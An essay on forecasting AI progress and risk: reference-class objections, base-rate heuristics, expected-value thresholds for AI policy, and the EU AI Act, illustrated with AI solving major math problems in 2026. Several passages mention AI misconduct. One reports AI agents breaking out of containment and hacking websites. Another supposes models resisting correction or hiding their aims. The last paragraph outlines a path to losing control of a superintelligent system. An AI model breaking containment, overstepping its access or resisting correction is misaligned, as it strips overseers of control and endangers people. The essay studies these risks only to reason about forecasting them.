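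Taking test scores more seriously would also have helped. Todd says his forecast was low because he didn't expect AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The gap turned out to be small or short-lived. That was hard to know in 2025, because AI had solved hardly any important open problems that forecasters could compare with its test scores. By October 2026 it had solved hundreds, so it was harder to justify still expecting the Riemann hypothesis to last until 2035.

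The long base rate moved forecasts in the wrong direction, mainly because using it meant assuming that one year of work on a problem is much like another. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of continuous work in under four days. Davidson dealt with a similar difficulty by counting research effort or computing power instead of calendar years, and a forecaster could have done the same here. But the forecaster would have had to guess how useful an hour of an AI agent's work was, and in 2025 it was probably almost useless on problems like these.

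There was also a causal reason to expect fast progress. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answers, as it can with proofs in Lean, and Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should work for "anything you can definitely test". But this argument couldn't be used to estimate when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem.

Being asked a question can be evidence about its answer. Mowshowitz describes how someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window. Claude answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz writes that Claude's biggest mistake was not considering that people might be asking because a proof had already been found.

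### One outcome, several explanations

A single success would be weak evidence that Mayland's method is better than the panel's. He gave twice the panel's probability that the institute would accept a solution by 2030, so an acceptance by then would favor his forecast over the panel's by a factor of about two. Someone who had given the two forecasts equal weight should then give his about two-thirds and the panel's about one-third. An acceptance would favor his forecast over the 4 percent base rate by a factor of about nine, which is stronger evidence but still far from proof.

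His most important step was to trust one statement by one executive. That worked, but it is also the hardest step to copy. The AI Forecast Ledger judged three predictions by other AI company leaders to be wrong, and a forecaster who had trusted those would have done badly. To find out whether trusting such remarks is a good policy, someone would have to collect them before knowing the outcomes and score them all.

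One person's correct prediction also doesn't show that the event could be forecast. A reader of Aaronson's blog wrote that the Riemann proof had been "very predictable" and pointed to his earlier messages and a bet. He may have reasoned well, but thousands of people make predictions about AI, so some would have been right about this by luck, and we hear from them afterwards.

The proof alone also can't show whether forecasters misjudged the problem or the AI. Häggström mentions the suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, accepted that this was possible, but replied that much more efficient ways to build AI might then also be easier to find than expected. AI solved hundreds of other problems in 2026, and forecasters are unlikely to have overestimated the difficulty of all of them, which makes it much more likely that they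 misjudged the AI.

Some forecasters may now be overcorrecting. On a real-money market, the implied chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent in the week after the proof. Mowshowitz thinks that 5 percent was too low but that the jump was an overreaction.

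## When "there is no reference class" is a fair objection and when it is an evasion

Someone who says an event has no reference class may mean only that a particular number has too little evidence behind it to justify a law. But people also say it to suggest that there is no need to worry, or that nothing in history could be reassuring. People on both sides of the AI debate do this. Five questions help separate the fair uses from the evasive ones, though each has exceptions.

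### Does the objection count against the objector too?

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical new technology. He thought people knew as little about where AI would lead as people at the start of the fossil fuel era knew about what it would bring. He called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future people might imagine, and concluded that we should go ahead with AI. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, using the name *safe uncertainty fallacy* for the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine.

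Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but few people would find that reassuring. He tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work:

- Hardly anything kills humanity, so the base rate is very low. But it depends on the class. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, while in about a dozen cases a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, which died out.
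- There are many possible futures, so each is unlikely. With a hundred ways for the starship's visit to end, death gets only 1 percent. But anyone can lower that further by inventing more peaceful endings.
- Without proof, the probability is zero. Early in the Covid pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was no evidence that it didn't, either.

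Cowen didn't promise that AI would be safe, and "It will be fine" is Alexander's summary of his position. But Cowen did point out that going ahead with fire turned out well on balance, which is an argument from a reference class. If we can't use earlier technologies to judge whether AI is dangerous, we can't use them to justify going ahead with it either.

Cowen's better argument is that people who think about AI for a long time may talk themselves into pessimism, because it's easier to describe how something could be destroyed than how a society will hold together. Researchers can test this psychological claim. In the 2022 tournament, months of discussion changed hardly anyone's mind.

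People who fear AI can make the opposite mistake by arguing that development must stop because nobody knows what will happen. Complete uncertainty supports neither conclusion. Alexander avoids this mistake by estimating a 33 percent chance that AI causes human extinction and presenting that estimate as a judgment he has to defend.

A one-sided default is fine if evidence supports it. If nobody has tested whether a new drug cures cancer, you should doubt that it does, because most drugs don't. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule about who bears the burden of proof isn't evidence of that kind.

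### Rules that always say no

A default can also seem well supported because it has nearly always been right. In another Astral Codex Ten post, *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Alexander describes a security guard who ignores every noise, a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin, and a futurist who denies that any invention will change anything. Each is right 99.9 percent of the time, but a rock with the same answer written on it would be just as accurate.

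In one of his stories, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any given year. Some of the queen's experts study the lava for warning signs, while others secretly consult a rock that reads "The volcano is not erupting". The queen promotes whoever has the best record. The rock's followers would probably still have a perfect record after 500 years, because the chance of no eruption in that time is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent.

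Suppose that a volcano erupts about once every 1,000 years, and that warning signs appear in 20 of those years and precede every eruption. The chance of an eruption in a year with warning signs is then 1 in 20, or 5 percent. Suppose also that an eruption does 500 times as much damage as an evacuation costs if people have not left. Over a typical thousand years, three policies would have the following results.

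| Policy | Years called correctly | Brier score (lower is better) | Total cost, in evacuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 99.9% | 0.00100 | 500 |
| Say 5 percent and evacuate when signs appear | 98.1% | 0.00095 | 20 |
| Warn and evacuate every year | 0.1% | 0.99900 | 1,000 |

The rock's constant forecast of a zero chance of eruption is right in more years than the forecasts of the experts who study the lava, and its Brier score is almost as good as theirs. But following the rock costs 25 times as much as following the experts. Its forecast is right only in years without an eruption, when nobody needed a forecast. The logarithmic score would give the rock an infinite penalty, but only after the volcano had erupted.

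Experts who secretly follow the rule can also make everybody else overconfident. In Alexander's example, someone who is 99.9 percent sure that nothing will happen consults several experts, who all agree, and becomes 99.999 percent sure. That increase in confidence would be justified only if the experts were about 100 times as likely to agree when nothing is going to happen as when something is. If they are all following the same rule, they'll agree either way. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people worried about AI copy each other too, because stating a high chance of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause.

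*Rock is Strong*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), gives the best defense of such rules, which is that false alarms also do harm. Over a 40-year career, Alexander's doctor might see 160,000 patients and miss three cancers, one of which nobody could have treated. That is one preventable death per 80,000 patients, and testing them all might do more harm through needless treatment. If only 2 percent of hurricane warnings come true, a port that cancels voyages after every warning may lose more than it saves. In the volcano example, if the signs appeared in half of all years, evacuating each time would be as bad as ignoring them.

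Mowshowitz also thinks a sensible guard treats the rule as a strong prior, ignoring the wind but not the sound of breaking glass. He doubts that "nothing ever changes" is right 99.9 percent of the time. A futurist who had to give probabilities every year for the growth of cryptocurrency, or for some country becoming a dictatorship, would have scored badly by now.

These are good reasons to keep a rule that usually gives the answer "no", but only where the harm is limited or the warnings carry little information. Mowshowitz agrees that the calculation looks very different for AI that might kill everyone. A former lifeguard who commented on his post estimated that about one in every 100,000 checks of the pool found somebody drowning. A lifeguard who never jumped in would have been right 99.999 percent of the time, but children would have died.

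Mowshowitz suggests that the queen should work out how often she ought to hear a warning and become suspicious if none comes. She could also have someone secretly dump something smelly beside the volcano to test whether her experts are checking.

### Is the target a precise number or any belief at all?

The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. It's fair to object that nobody could show the last digit should be an 8, but it's much harder to avoid having any belief about the size of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. They reply that this is about a thousand times too high for the label. So although they reject precise estimates, they still distinguish between 15 percent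 and 0.015 percent.

A forecaster who can't defend a single probability may be able to defend a range. If an action is worth taking at every probability in the range, the forecaster can recommend it without settling on one number, and if it's worth taking at none of them, the forecaster can reject it. If the answer changes within the range, the forecaster needs more evidence or a further rule, such as preferring the more cautious option.

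The middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave estimates of extinction risk from 0.25 to 12 percent. This range describes the spread between experts, and each expert may have had a narrower one in mind. But someone who adopted it as their own would have some idea of the risk, because they would be ruling out both one in a million and 50 percent. The limits of a range can still be as hard to justify as a single number. Tetlock gave an honest range for intelligent life elsewhere in the Milky Way, but it was too wide to help anyone decide anything.

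Two forecasters can also give the same probability with very different confidence. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who studied national security forecasts, divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend their work, think the evidence behind forecasts of extinction from AI is not very reliable and that reasonable people disagree widely about those forecasts.

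A government has a reason to wait if a year of research could move an estimate from 3 percent to 0.4 percent, but it gains little by waiting if nothing it could learn would change the estimate much.

Sometimes it is fair to reject any numerical probability. As the regulator's example showed, nobody can give a useful probability to a specific mechanism that no one has thought of yet.

### When a decision needs the number

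Suppose that a loss L has probability p, and that an action costing C would cut this probability by a fraction r. The probability falls from p to p(1 − r), so the expected loss falls by prL. The action is worth taking if that saving exceeds the cost, which means

p > C/(rL)

Suppose a government values avoiding an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, and is considering three policies. Its advisers disagree about whether the risk is 0.4 percent or 3 percent, roughly the median estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts.

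| Policy | Cost | Cut in the risk | Worth taking above | If the risk is 0.4% | If the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | $10 billion | 5% | 0.2% | yes | yes |
| Limits on the largest training runs | $500 billion | 25% | 2% | no | yes |
| A long halt to development | $3 trillion | 50% | 6% | no | no |

The advisers can agree to adopt the safety tests and reject the halt without settling their disagreement. The tests save an expected $20 billion at the lower estimate and $150 billion at the higher one. Only the choice about limits on training depends on who is right. If the government thinks each estimate is equally likely to be correct, the average is 1.7 percent, just too low to justify the limits. But if the true figure is 3 percent, the limits would be worth $250 billion more than they cost. Finding out for certain before deciding would therefore be worth up to half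 that, or $125 billion.

The formula depends on L as much as on p. Some people count the loss of everyone who might ever live, which makes L so large that the formula justifies almost any action at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. A government that wants to compare policies needs a finite value for L, and it should check whether it would make the same choice with a smaller one.

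The fraction r may be even less certain than p. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would increase existential risk, r is negative and no value of p justifies the restrictions. People who argue only about p may therefore miss the main disagreement.

It also has to be clear what p assumes. A commenter on their essay pointed out that a forecaster can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect one, but AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. The commenter concluded that probabilities are useless here, but a government can still use them to compare the future it expects with the policy to the future it expects without it. A forecaster who gives only an overall chance of doom hasn't made that comparison.

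The European Union's AI Act shows how lawmakers can proceed when they can't measure the probability of harm. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Yet according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, neither the original impact assessment nor the later guidelines gave a method for calculating risk. The Act mostly sorts AI systems by use. It bans some uses, imposes duties on uses such as helping judges interpret the law, and leaves the rest alone.

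In that analysis, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall interpret this as putting severity first and then weighing it against the purpose of the system and the burden of regulation. For example, the Act bans software that reads employees' emotions at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. For the most powerful general-purpose models, whose harms are especially hard to list, the version adopted in 2024 uses computing power as a stand-in and presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

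This works best for duties that cost little, like the safety tests in the table, because they are worth imposing even if the harm is improbable. It works less well for expensive duties, since somebody still has to judge whether the harm is plausible. An alien invasion, for example, would be extremely severe, but governments sensibly don't prepare for one. The Act leaves part of that judgment to companies, which can escape some duties by arguing that their system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this invites "risk hacking", where companies choose whichever way of measuring risk puts their system in a lower category.

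### What sort of novelty is it?

"There is no reference class" is nearly always false of a new case of a familiar kind, such as a company's next model. It may be true when a quantity reaches a new level, but forecasters can still extend the trend. For a new kind of thing, they may have a causal model, and for an outcome nobody has described, they may have nothing. Anyone who makes the objection should therefore say which kind of novelty they mean.

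People often defend the objection for one sort of event and then apply it to another. Extinction from AI may have no precedent, but that doesn't make next year's AI test scores unpredictable. Someone who predicts those scores well also isn't necessarily a good judge of extinction risk.

The labels can mislead, though, because people have to apply them before they know the outcome. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb thought they could model their new kind of device, and were wrong. AI's progress in mathematics surprised people in the other direction. When AI models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, many mathematicians were shocked but didn't expect the result to tell them much about research. As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains, Olympiad problems, unlike open questions, have known answers. Solving an open problem looked like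 a new kind of achievement, but AI did it about as soon as someone who ignored that distinction would have predicted from the trend in test scores.

### Is there a mechanism, and what does it predict?

Anyone who says "AI is different" should be able to say what causes the difference and what we should see as a result. Eric Schmidt did both in his July 2025 forecast about mathematics, which Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

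Schmidt's wording was vague, though. In a podcast interview dated July 17 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025), he said it was "likely, in my opinion" that AI-based "world class mathematicians" would emerge "in the next one year", but he named no problem they would solve. He reasoned that mathematics and programming use a more limited language than ordinary speech, and that an AI system can practice them endlessly with more electricity, without data or sensors from the outside world.

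His year ended on July 17, 2026. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Four days after the deadline, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that dates from 1939. The Navier-Stokes proof came in September. In October, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released results that fill 372 papers.

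"World class mathematicians" is too vague to pass the clairvoyance test, so nobody can say exactly when the forecast came true. If a mathematician is someone who proves important new theorems, Schmidt was right or a couple of months early. If a mathematician also has to choose the questions, Schmidt may have been too optimistic, since VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Marcus's "pure fantasy" was a much worse forecast under either definition, because it ruled out what happened within 15 months. The phrase is too short to show whether he objected to the date, to the word "mathematicians" or to the whole idea.

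This success isn't a good reason to trust Schmidt's dates in general. Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* covers a forecast he made in April 2025, but Todd notes that AI still hadn't had large effects on employment by October 2026. The Harvard Crimson (2025) reported that in December 2025 Schmidt said "many people believe" there would be AI mathematicians in the next year, which moved the deadline back by five months and attributed the forecast to others. His mechanism helps explain the mixed record, because it was a good reason to expect AI to improve quickly at mathematics and programming but didn't cover how fast employers would replace their staff.

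Marcus (2026) was more specific after OpenAI's October release. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, he complained that the company hadn't disclosed its procedure or how often the model failed. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or might only combine Lean with artificial training data in a field where computers can check the answers. Schmidt used a similar mechanism to predict fast progress in mathematics, while Marcus uses it to doubt that the progress will spread to other fields. Both could be right, and we can find out by watching how AI does at work that no computer can check.

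People can sometimes recognize a difference before they can explain it. Doctors who saw a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan in late 2019 were right to suspect a new disease before anyone had identified the virus, because the cases didn't fit the familiar pattern. Someone who can neither explain why a new case would differ from past ones nor point to any observation that does has little reason to set the past cases aside.

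### What would change your mind?

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that he and many other computer scientists used to say there would be plenty of warning before AI took over the world. AI agents would break out of containment and hack websites, and AI would solve major mathematics problems, perhaps even the Millennium problems, and that would be the time to panic. He writes that all of this has now happened, and he is exasperated by people who respond that nobody ever doubted it would and then pick a new milestone.

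It's reasonable to pick a new milestone if you also change your estimate. Suppose you gave AI a 1 percent chance of taking over by 2050, and thought AI was ten times as likely to solve a Millennium problem in the 2020s if a takeover was coming than if it wasn't. If AI then solves one, your odds should rise from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent. If you're still at 1 percent, you should explain why the event was weaker evidence than you expected.

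People who are very worried should also be able to say what evidence would lower their estimate. One example might be models continuing to accept correction as they become more capable, even when resisting would help them reach their goals. If they would dismiss every such result as the model hiding its aims, their belief can't be tested, as some skeptics complain.

The most and least worried participants in the 2022 tournament expected much the same events in the short term, so someone who has no good answer may still be arguing in good faith. When the evidence that would settle a disagreement is decades away, it helps to look for policies both sides can accept, like the safety tests.

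### Four arguments put to the test

It is fair to object that there is no reference class when someone argues that the law must restrict AI because it has a 3 percent chance of causing extinction. Controlling a system more capable than people is a new kind of problem, and the estimate depends mostly on judgment. Even if the 3 percent were right, it wouldn't be enough to justify the law, which also depends on its cost and how much it would reduce the risk. Supporters could improve the argument by giving a range, explaining where it comes from, and showing that the law would be worth passing even if the risk were near the bottom of that range. If they can't show this, they need better evidence or a less costly law.

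Saying "it has never happened, so we need not plan for it" is usually an evasion. The fact that an event has never happened is reassuring only if it has had many real chances to happen. Cosmic rays have long caused collisions like those in particle colliders without disaster, which is good evidence that colliders are safe. There is no similar record for AI far more capable than people, because nobody has built such AI yet.

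Pointing out that earlier warnings were wrong doesn't help either. In an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander describes a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug, but the patient takes it and is fine. If the patient keeps raising the dose and the doctor keeps objecting, the doctor may be wrong many times before the patient reaches a dangerous dose. The early mistakes show that the danger starts at a higher dose than the doctor feared, but not that every dose is safe.

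People who say "electricity took decades, so AI will" have a stronger case if they mean that businesses will take decades to reorganize around AI. They can name causes, such as retraining and regulation, and Schmidt, who expects AI to advance very quickly, also thinks that companies change slowly and governments even more slowly. The evidence is mixed, since AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP but has spread through workplaces faster than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected. Anyone who makes this argument should say how fast AI would have to spread to prove them wrong. The argument becomes an evasion when people use it to predict what AI will be able to do, because the slow spread of electricity through factories was no reason to expect, for example, that the Riemann hypothesis would survive 2026.

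The last argument is that superintelligence lies outside every sample, so no history counts. This is fair if it means that a long record of controlling tools and weaker AI systems can't show that people would keep control of a much more capable one. But rejecting all history would also rule out evidence that people worried about AI rely on, such as what humans did to other species and how companies behave when they race each other. Some of the steps that could lead to a loss of control are ordinary. Companies would have to release a system before they understood it, their tests would have to miss a serious fault, and people would have to give the system access to money and computers. Each of these steps has a history that a forecaster can use to estimate how likely it is, even though nobody has a record of what a superintelligent system would do next.
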